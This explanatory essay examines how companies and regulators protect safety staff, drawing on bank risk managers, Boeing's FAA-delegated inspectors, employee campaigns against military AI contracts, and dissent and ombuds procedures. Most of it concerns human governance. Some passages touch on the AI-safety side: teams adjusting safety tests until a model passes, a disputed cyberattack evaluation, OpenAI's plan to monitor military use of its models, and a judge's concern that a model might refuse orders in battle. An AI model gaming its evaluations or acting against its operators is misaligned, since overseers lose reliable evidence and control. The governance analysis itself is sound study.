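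The bank used a fixed rule to decide which applications needed this approval, based on the borrower's credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Berg could therefore compare loans just on either side of the cutoff. In May 2009 the bank extended the rule to more loans, which allowed a second test. Berg found in both tests that a risk manager's involvement cut defaults by more than half.

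The risk managers accepted about 80 percent of the applications they reviewed, so they did not achieve this by rejecting most applicants. They had reasons to be neither too lenient nor too strict, because colleagues blamed them when too many loans went bad and the bank expected them to approve a certain share. Some of the people they rejected would presumably have repaid, and default rates don't measure that lost business.

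A numerical rule is less reliable when the people it restrains also supply the numbers. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl) studied lending based on data alone. Loan officers paid by volume entered an application several times to get it over the cut-off, and loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. An AI product team that ran its own safety tests could similarly adjust them until its model passed.

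### Boeing employees who approve aircraft for the government

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its inspection work to manufacturers. Boeing has had this authority in its current form since 2009. A Boeing unit of more than 1,000 employees approves designs, witnesses tests and inspects aircraft. In this work, they represent the FAA and must act independently of Boeing, which must protect them from interference. But Boeing still employs them and sets their pay.

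Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In 2020 the House transportation committee reported the results of a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the unit members who responded, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing's arrangements did not make these employees independent enough.

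After the crashes, Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee in 2019, and the company began moving all its engineers from the business units' reporting lines to the chief engineer's. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and separated the management of the delegated unit from the design engineers. In 2022 it gave unit members an ombudsperson. Congress also made it unlawful for supervisors at aircraft makers to interfere with unit members' delegated work.

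Congress had also ordered an outside review. An expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analyzed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), concluded that the reorganization had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. Managers could still punish a unit member through salary or furlough rankings. Some members said their bosses had treated them differently, or changed their assignments, after they raised concerns.

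The new reporting lines had not fully taken effect either. Some engineers in the unit had little contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. A company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety, the Associated Press reported (Koenig, 2024).

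The FAA sometimes failed to support its own representatives. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. An employee who risks a manager's anger to enforce a rule is unlikely to do so again if the regulator then overrules the decision.

The panel's evidence has limits. Some employees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, and the panel did not estimate how often retaliation occurred. Boeing supplied no measurements showing whether its reforms worked, so members of the panel concluded that the company was not monitoring them. Executives had a small financial incentive to care about safety, as the product safety measure accounted for about 4 percent of their annual incentive award for 2022.

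In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, most of them addressed to Boeing. A year later, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of Boeing's ODA unit to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. If the allegation is true, unit members still faced pressure after the reforms, but this one was still willing to find against the company. The same month it proposed the fine, the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue final safety certificates for some aircraft, alternating with FAA inspectors.

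### What AI companies could copy

An AI company could give its head of safety direct access to the board without waiting for a new law. The bank studies suggest that this access works best when directors know enough to question what they hear. In almost 70 percent of the yearly records that Ellul and Yerramilli examined, the board's risk committee had no independent director with experience in finance. AI company directors who cannot follow an argument about a model's test results would similarly have to trust whoever explained them most confidently.

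Companies can also protect safety staff's pay, but a fixed salary would not be enough where employees hold company stock. If blocking a launch would reduce the company's value by 5 percent, a safety engineer with $1 million of stock would lose $50,000 by blocking it, even if no manager retaliated. A company could pay safety staff a larger share of their compensation in cash, or have people outside the product and research groups set their pay and rank them in layoffs.

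Banks show why a regulator matters even where companies have their own risk staff. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) found that large banks became riskier after a 2018 US law relaxed their supervision. The banks also became more profitable, so their executives had little reason to object. A government could authorize named employees of AI companies to approve safety tests on its behalf. The Boeing cases suggest that these employees would need a way to challenge a manager at the regulator who made a private agreement with their employer.

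Other features of banking are harder to reproduce. The bank Berg studied counted a loan as in default if payment was 90 days late or the borrower seemed unlikely to pay, and it could check the risk manager's judgment within two years. AI companies have no definition of failure this simple for most of the harms their staff worry about. Their release committees do use thresholds for a model's dangerous abilities, but the harm also depends on who uses the model and how.

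Serious AI accidents are also too rare to reveal quickly whether safety staff make a difference. Suppose a company releases ten models a year, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that a stronger safety team would halve that chance. The company's chance of going ten years without a disaster would be 13 percent with the weaker team and 37 percent with the stronger one. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the safety team was effective. Near misses and test results provide more data, but only if the company records them honestly.

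The largest difference from AI companies is legal. An airliner cannot enter service without FAA-required approvals, and the Boeing employee who grants one has a legal duty to be independent. An AI safety employee who objects to a release usually has no comparable legal role. Lawmakers could create a similar duty, but the results of Dodd-Frank suggest that requiring companies to appoint a chief safety officer would do little by itself. The law would also have to require that officer's approval for some releases and bar the chief executive from setting the officer's pay.

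## Military contracts, lobbying and collective pressure from staff

The chief executive or a few senior colleagues decide on weapons contracts and political donations, often in secret, whereas an employee who objects to a product feature can usually take it up with a product manager. The other party may also be a government that can punish the company for refusing. Ethics and safety staff seldom have a formal part in these decisions. Most of the pressure has come from large groups of engineers and researchers, many of whom have no ethics duties.

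### How political disputes differ from product disputes

Release committees assess what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but they don't usually decide who may buy it. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses comes closer to doing so, since it considers how a customer plans to use a product. But a large government contract also affects the company's relations with a state, and executives tend to decide such matters themselves or leave them to a policy department like the one that opposed Facebook's integrity staff.

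Secrecy weakens any review that takes place. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the models. An ethics employee at such a company can examine a contract before the company signs it but may never learn whether the customer followed it.

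Refusing a government's terms can also cost a company far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. By Anthropic's account, the government's response after it rejected the Pentagon's terms in 2026 cost it billions of dollars in business. A chief executive who shares staff objections to a contract may still sign it to avoid losses that large.

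### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai about Project Maven, the Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. They asked him to cancel Google's part in it and to promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". Gizmodo reported that about a dozen people resigned. In June, Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Within days, Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work.

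The contract was small at first, but Google executives expected it to grow to $250 million a year, according to emails The Intercept obtained. That October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Google might have lost the bid anyway, so it is unclear how much money the principles cost it.

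In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law. World politics had changed since 2018, and Google may have had good reasons to reconsider. But the employees who had won the ban had no say in its removal, because it was in a document that Google could change without their agreement.

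Google had also become harsher toward some protesters. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people, by the organizers' count, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google said the protesters had disrupted their colleagues' work. A sit-in is easier to punish than a petition, so the dismissals don't prove that Google would have responded the same way to another letter with 4,000 signatures.

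### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft partly gave way to employees who objected to its contracts with the Israeli military, but it also dismissed several of them. The employee group No Azure for Apartheid wanted the company to end all of these contracts. The military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, during the war in Gaza. In April 2025 two engineers interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event, and the company ended their employment. In May it said that an internal inquiry and an outside firm had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

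In August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help investigate. Later that month the company fired four employees over protests at its headquarters, including two who had joined a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. On September 25 Smith announced that the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

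Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get, partly because it had made privacy commitments to customers. Employees had raised the issue for more than a year, but outsiders supplied the evidence that changed the decision. The change was also much narrower than the group had demanded, since Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Microsoft said it had dismissed the protesters for breaking company rules, and occupying an executive's office was clearly a violation.

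In November 2025 Microsoft added an option called Trusted Technology Review to its internal reporting portal. Employees can use it, anonymously or by name, to raise concerns about how the company develops or deploys its technology. Smith also promised closer scrutiny of contracts that raise human rights questions before the company signs them. The option lets employees raise objections that don't involve misconduct, but they still have to know that a contract exists to object to it.

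### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's staff did not have to persuade their chief executive to resist the Pentagon's demands. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms governing the Pentagon's use had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

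Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He based his position partly on how the company's models had behaved in training and testing, so technical staff supplied some of the reasons for the refusal, although Amodei conducted the negotiation.

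On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services, which would have meant declaring it essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

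The courts have disagreed about the designations. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

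On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

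The judges also differed over how dangerous Anthropic's restrictions were. The appeals court's majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and that the government had conceded they were no riskier than other "black box" AI models. Both positions can be reasonable, because a model might refuse an order in battle without anyone at the company interfering. But the disputed restrictions were contract terms, and deleting them would not by itself have changed how the model behaved.

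### Agreements at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after Anthropic's talks failed. Sam Altman had said that week that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. According to an Atlantic article relayed by Hvylya, he was already negotiating with the Pentagon at the time.

OpenAI planned to enforce its limits differently from Anthropic. A source told Axios that the company wanted to keep improving its own monitoring systems and have researchers with security clearances track how the military used its models (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). It also wanted to run the models only in the cloud, which would keep them off devices such as autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the final agreement included these protections.

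This approach has an advantage over Anthropic's, since researchers with clearances might notice misuse that Anthropic could not have seen. Its weakness is the definition of misuse. OpenAI's published contract language allowed all lawful purposes and tied its limit on autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. Anthropic had objected that some surveillance could be lawful and still go too far. Within days, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the company added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

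Employees had tried to keep the companies from undercutting each other. In the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the Pentagon's demands. The Decoder counted 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI at first, and Fortune reported nearly 900 by March 10. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft joined the wider campaign, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement.

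Google signed a similar agreement anyway, and more than 600 employees protested in another letter. Fortune reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also agreed to such contracts by May. Once OpenAI had signed, refusing would have made little difference to the Pentagon and exposed Google to the treatment Anthropic had received. The signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* understood this problem but had no way to make every company refuse at once.

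### The union at Google DeepMind

A union could negotiate a promise that Google could not change on its own. In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind in London voted to seek recognition alongside another union, Unite. Of the union members who voted, 98 percent were in favor. Their demands included that Google stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and restore the pledge it dropped in 2025, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service.

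Later talks also failed to satisfy the unions. On November 12 they asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. They hope to represent about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. A union official complained that DeepMind's management left the talks to HR and labor relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that Google had meanwhile agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a change in the law.

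The organizers want a right to refuse projects for ethical reasons, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), which draws partly on interviews with two anonymous union supporters. They could win the ballot without gaining that right. DeepMind argues that it would have to negotiate only over matters such as holidays and hours. British law supports much of that argument, because compulsory recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more.

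A right to refuse would protect the employee who used it, but Google could reassign the work as long as enough colleagues were willing. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been part of the union effort, resigned in October over the company's military contracts without waiting for such a right (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

### Donations and state laws

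Researchers may have influenced OpenAI's politics more than its military work. Some of them had publicly criticized a pro-AI political group to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman then dropped his plan to give the group another $25 million. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI had recently supported an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent auditing.

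OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson called internal debate "a good thing" but said the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its technology and how fast it was advancing. Other people close to AI companies told Curi that executives had adapted to political hostility and safety incidents, and that they now expected regulation and wanted to shape it.

These explanations are compatible. The safety incidents of summer 2026 gave researchers better arguments and gave executives reasons to change course that were unrelated to the researchers. The donation is more suggestive of staff influence because employees had objected to that particular group, but the timing alone can't show whether Brockman would have made it if they had stayed quiet.

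Some evidence of staff influence comes from people who dislike it. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The source may have been exaggerating to embarrass the company, and a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner. Still, someone trying to make the researchers seem unimportant would be unlikely to say this. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on October 1 showed that their influence had limits.

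### Where the leverage comes from

AI companies listen to leading researchers because replacing them is hard. Curi reported that competition for these researchers pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

Ethics staff rarely have as much leverage over military contracts as leading researchers do. Suppose a contract earns a company $100 million a year and losing a leading researcher would cost it $25 million in delayed work. If five such researchers credibly threatened to leave, the company would lose more by keeping the contract than by dropping it. If losing an ethics specialist would cost $500,000, more than 200 of them would have to make the same threat, and few companies employ that many. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why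 ethics staff often need researchers as allies.

Researchers may not see military contracts as a priority. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States seemed more concerned about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts. Problems that affect small groups of users may get even less support from the researchers a company most fears losing.

A threat to resign is more credible when the employee has an acceptable employer to join. In 2018 a Google engineer who objected to drone work could find a job at many technology companies. By May 2026 most of the leading American AI companies had agreed to military contracts, so an engineer with the same objection had far fewer employers to choose from.

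Public letters show employees how many colleagues agree with them, and a company can't easily punish hundreds of signers. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The request didn't require any company to act alone, which was the problem that had defeated the letters about the Pentagon. By late September Altman had publicly called for a slowdown, which was easier for him to support if it also bound OpenAI's rivals.

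The number of signatures is a poor measure of employees' leverage, however. In July 2026, more than 4,500 Google workers asked for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. That is more than signed the Maven letter, but employees who fear losing their jobs can't credibly threaten to quit. When labor is plentiful, a company may even welcome resignations from employees it finds troublesome. DeepMind's organizers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too.

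### Whether employees have a mandate

Nobody elected AI researchers to make defense policy, and a small group of highly paid specialists does not represent the public. Critics have argued similarly against Anthropic itself. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute said that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The objection applies at least as strongly to employees, who are not responsible for running the company.

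The usual reply is that refusing to build or sell something is different from deciding public policy. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude if it preferred another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Executives have no public mandate either. If employees kept quiet about a $25 million donation, private individuals would still control the company's political influence, and lawmakers would still have to vote on any bill it supported.

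This reply is convincing when one company refuses, because the government can buy elsewhere. It is weaker if every capable company refuses together, as *We Will Not Be Divided* urged. The Pentagon would then have no capable supplier, and the refusal would work much like a veto until the government compelled a company to cooperate or built its own system.

Employees have a stronger claim to be heard when they know something that officials don't, such as how often a model makes mistakes, than when they simply disagree with a lawful policy. Anthropic's position on surveillance included both kinds of objection. The company said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which its staff could test. It also said that existing law was inadequate, which is for voters and legislators to decide.

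## How concern channels, grievance procedures and ombuds offices work

Companies built concern channels, grievance procedures and ombuds offices mainly for problems such as fraud, harassment and unfair dismissal, so a dispute over the safety of an AI model may not fit any of them.

In a hypothetical case, a company is three weeks from releasing a new model when it tests whether the model can carry out a cyberattack without human help. If the model succeeds in at least half of its attempts, the company must add stronger safeguards, which would delay the release. The model succeeds in 35 of 100 attempts, fails in 35 and crashes the test software in the other 30. The testing team counts the crashes as failures and reports a success rate of 35 percent. One of its researchers would exclude the crashes, which makes the rate 35 out of 70, or 50 percent. Her manager disagrees because a real attacker's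 software would sometimes crash too.

| | Concern channel | Grievance procedure | Ombuds office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the matter | Compliance or HR, often through an outside hotline firm | A manager, then a panel or an outsider | The ombuds |
| Who investigates | Compliance, HR, legal or security staff | Whoever hears the grievance | Nobody, formally |
| Who decides | Managers, after the investigator reports | A manager, a panel or an arbitrator | The employee and the managers involved |
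| What the employee learns | That the case has closed, and sometimes the result | The ruling | Their options, and any reply the ombuds can get |
| Main limit | Poor at judging decisions that broke no rule | Usually covers only the employee's own treatment | Cannot impose a solution |

### Concern channels

A report usually arrives through a web form or telephone line. Compliance staff check that nobody accused in the report will handle it, then pass it to an investigator. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and works out whether anyone broke a law or company rule. Managers choose the remedy. Someone who reported anonymously can often log in again to answer questions and see when the case has closed. The company may keep the details of any punishment private.

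This works well for questions such as whether someone forged an invoice. In the invented case, the investigator could find out whether the testing team hid the crashes from the executives approving the release. If the team hid them, the researcher has exposed possible misconduct. If the team described them openly in its report, the investigator will probably find only a disagreement between experts and close the case, because a compliance officer has no special ability to judge whether a crash should count as a failure.

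Anonymity is also of limited use when few people know about a problem. If six people know about the crashes, the details that make the report convincing also narrow down who wrote it. The researcher could leave those details out, but then the investigator would have little to check.

### Grievance procedures

Unions negotiate grievance steps with the employer, and the last step is usually arbitration. Non-union companies write their own procedures, often starting with an open-door policy that lets employees take a complaint past their manager to a more senior one. The senior manager may know the business well but also has to work with the manager who made the disputed decision.

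Some companies next offer peer review. A panel, often with more coworkers than managers, hears both sides and votes on whether the manager applied company policy correctly. The company may agree in advance to accept the panel's decision. The panel can reverse a suspension that broke company policy, but it usually cannot change the policy.

In mediation, an outsider helps both sides reach an agreement but cannot force one on them. An arbitrator holds a private hearing and issues a decision that is usually binding and hard to appeal. Arbitration typically covers legal claims, such as discrimination or unpaid wages, and some employers require staff to give up the right to take those claims to court. Google stopped requiring this in 2019, after about 20,000 employees walked out over its handling of sexual harassment.

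A grievance about the release from the researcher in the invented case would probably fail at the outset, because the decision concerns a product, not her. She would have a grievance if her manager removed her from the testing team for objecting. A panel might then return her to the team, but the model could stay on the market with the original test result.

A company could give its safety staff a somewhat broader right without letting a panel control its product plans. For example, staff could file a grievance if someone deletes their finding from a safety report, and the panel would decide only whether executives should have seen the finding. Such a right would have helped the Google reviewers whose recommendation against releasing Bard disappeared from their document.

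### Ombuds offices

The International Ombuds Association, the main professional body for this work, sets four standards.

- Independence means that the ombuds stands outside the ordinary management structure, has access to the top of the organization and holds no other job there that could cause a conflict.
- Impartiality means that the ombuds represents neither the employee nor the company. The ombuds can argue for a fair process but not for one side's preferred result.
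- Confidentiality means that the ombuds does not reveal who visited or what they discussed without permission. The exception is an imminent risk of serious harm, and the ombuds decides whether one exists.
- Informality means that the ombuds takes no part in formal investigations or rulings and keeps no case records for the company. Talking to the ombuds also does not count as officially notifying the company of a problem.

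An ombuds could help the researcher prepare for a conversation with a senior executive, explain how the concern channel works or arrange for her and her manager to talk. With her permission, the ombuds could also ask the head of safety whether the people approving the release knew about the crashes. If nobody had told them, this might solve the problem within a day.

The same standards explain why an ombuds cannot stop the release. Ruling for the researcher would mean taking a side, which impartiality forbids. It would also require evidence, a record and a chance for the testing team to answer, so the process would no longer be informal. The team might learn who had complained. An ombuds office with a veto would in effect be another safety committee, and employees would lose a place to talk before deciding whether to make an accusation.

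An ombuds is better at passing on a pattern of complaints than a single technical objection. If researchers from four teams complain about rushed tests in the same month, the ombuds can tell the chief executive that staff distrust the testing schedule without identifying any of them. But a warning about 30 crashes in one test would narrow the source to a handful of people, so the researcher who raises it may have to choose between staying anonymous and giving executives enough detail to act.

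Because a conversation with an ombuds is off the record, an employee may also need to file a formal report to start an investigation or protect her legal position. The ombuds can explain this but cannot file the report for her.

### Procedures for expert disagreement

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, can challenge the agency's technical, legal or policy conclusions without accusing anyone of misconduct. They can use the non-concurrence process to disagree with a draft, or file a differing professional opinion once the agency has adopted a position. The NRC's (2023) rules for these opinions set a target for almost every step.

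| Step | Who acts | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Informal discussion | The employee and the managers responsible | None |
| Screening of the written objection | Program manager and head of the enforcement office | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick solution | Program manager, the employee and the official who will decide | 10 |
| Choice of a panel | The same people and the head of the enforcement office | 10 |
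| Panel report | Normally three experts | 75 |
| Decision, with reasons | Head of the responsible office or region, or a deputy | 135 from the original filing |
| Appeal | The agency's top career official or the commissioners | 77 |

The employee must describe the existing position, explain what could go wrong if the agency keeps it and propose alternatives. The employee can also suggest panel members, one of whom normally serves. Panel members cannot have authority over the employee and, where possible, should not have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the issues before the review starts, which makes the panel less likely to answer a weaker objection than the one the employee made. The panel should not consider the employee's motives.

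The panel's conclusions do not bind the official who decides. The program also excludes fully anonymous objections. Full anonymity would make a scientific discussion hard to run, because nobody could question the person objecting. However, a manager can agree to submit an objection for an employee who wants confidentiality.

The old timetable was far too slow for an AI release. At 135 business days, a decision would take about 27 weeks, and an appeal another 15 weeks. The NRC revised the program in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives new targets of 11 to 21 business days for differing professional opinions and 11 to 15 for non-concurrences, which had taken 59. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days. The agency plans to save time by having assigned staff work on nothing else, checking whether it has already answered the same objection,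 and spending less effort on issues with little effect on safety.

Mike King, the NRC's top career official, told the magazine that the faster process would be just as thorough. Full-time reviewers could save a lot of time, but two trials, both of them non-concurrences, are weak evidence. Sorting cases by their importance for safety can also prejudge a dispute, because the employee and the agency may disagree about how important the issue is. In the invented case, someone who accepted the 35 percent figure would give the researcher's objection a low priority.

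Staff rarely use the program. According to King, the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and gets about ten or fewer formal objections. Most disagreements may end in ordinary conversation, as the NRC intends, but fear probably keeps some people from filing. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of employees who had filed formal objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterward, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 percent thought the agency had passed them over for promotion. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

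These are the employees' own accounts, and some might have received poor reviews anyway, but the NRC's inspector general confirmed several of the complaints about reviews. The agency studied the problem again in a 100-page report in January 2018, which it used when it revised the rules in 2023. Renee Pedersen, who wrote the report, had managed the program for many years, according to Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. A detailed procedure can give an objection a fair hearing and still fail to protect the employee who raised it from an annoyed manager.

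The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for employees who disagree with foreign policy and cannot get a full hearing through ordinary routes. Messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, which sends copies to the secretary of state and other senior officials. The staff should acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. No independent panel weighs the arguments, and the reply may simply defend the existing policy.

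In July 2021, 23 employees at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and to urge the department to speed up evacuations. Secretary of State Antony Blinken reviewed the message, and officials said that contingency planning had already begun. Kabul fell about a month later. The warning was accurate and reached the right person, but it is hard to tell whether it changed anything.

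Outsiders know less about the State Department's Dissent Channel than about the NRC's program. The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* notes that the NRC, unlike the State Department, publishes how often staff use its channel, what they object to and how the agency resolves each case. A low number of dissent messages doesn't prove that staff agree with a policy. *Stifling Dissent*, from the government watchdog POGO, reports that top diplomats and military officials expressed profound doubts about the Afghanistan war in confidential interviews with an independent government office.

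An AI company could use the NRC's method for the disputed cyberattack test. A panel of three experts, including one the researcher suggested, could read the test logs and rerun the 30 crashed attempts within two weeks. The executive in charge could still approve the release but would have to explain why in writing. The company would also need a rule that held the release until the panel finished, since customers might otherwise get the model before the review ended.

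### The "Right to Warn" proposals

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because those protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of AI's risks are not yet regulated. The researcher in the invented case has this problem because she can't name a law that forbids counting crashes as failures.

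The signers asked companies to adopt four principles:

- to stop using agreements that prevent criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding money they have earned
- to let current and former employees report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets
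- not to retaliate against employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* presented the letter as evidence of a chilling effect across the industry. Thirteen signatories are too few to show how common the fear of speaking out was, but their second proposal, to let staff take concerns to an independent technical organization, would fix a weakness in company hotlines. Such an organization could judge a disputed test, which a compliance officer usually can't. However, the company would have to share secret test results with it and trust it not to leak them.

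### OpenAI's policy

Under its current Raising Concerns Policy, from January, OpenAI (2026) handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, the legal or compliance department, or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, and an investigator then decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. Except in unusual circumstances, the person who made the report gets an update within 30 days. In cases such as harassment or retaliation, the company may check in with that person 30 to 45 days after the investigation ends.

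OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches. If that fails, they can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line. The compliance team consults experts and determines whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can close the matter or take it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends but sets no deadline.

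This procedure could correct a decision that executives made without important facts. If the Safety Advisory Group had seen only the 35 percent figure, the compliance team would have a strong reason to send the group the researcher's concern. If the group had known about the crashes and agreed to count them as failures, the compliance team could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision. The researcher could then appeal no further under the policy, even if most outside experts agreed with her.

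OpenAI's distinction between misconduct and a safety concern may depend on intent. Its examples of misconduct include intentional violations of its AI safety policies, while its examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework. An employee who finds a breach may be unable to tell whether it was deliberate without an investigation. OpenAI could avoid this problem by using its formal process for any credible report that someone had violated the framework.

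OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. Its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs to be able to criticize an employee who once raised a concern, but the exception matters because poor reviews were the most common complaint in the NRC survey. An employee who received a poor review would need evidence that it was not honest, such as a sudden drop in ratings from the same manager.

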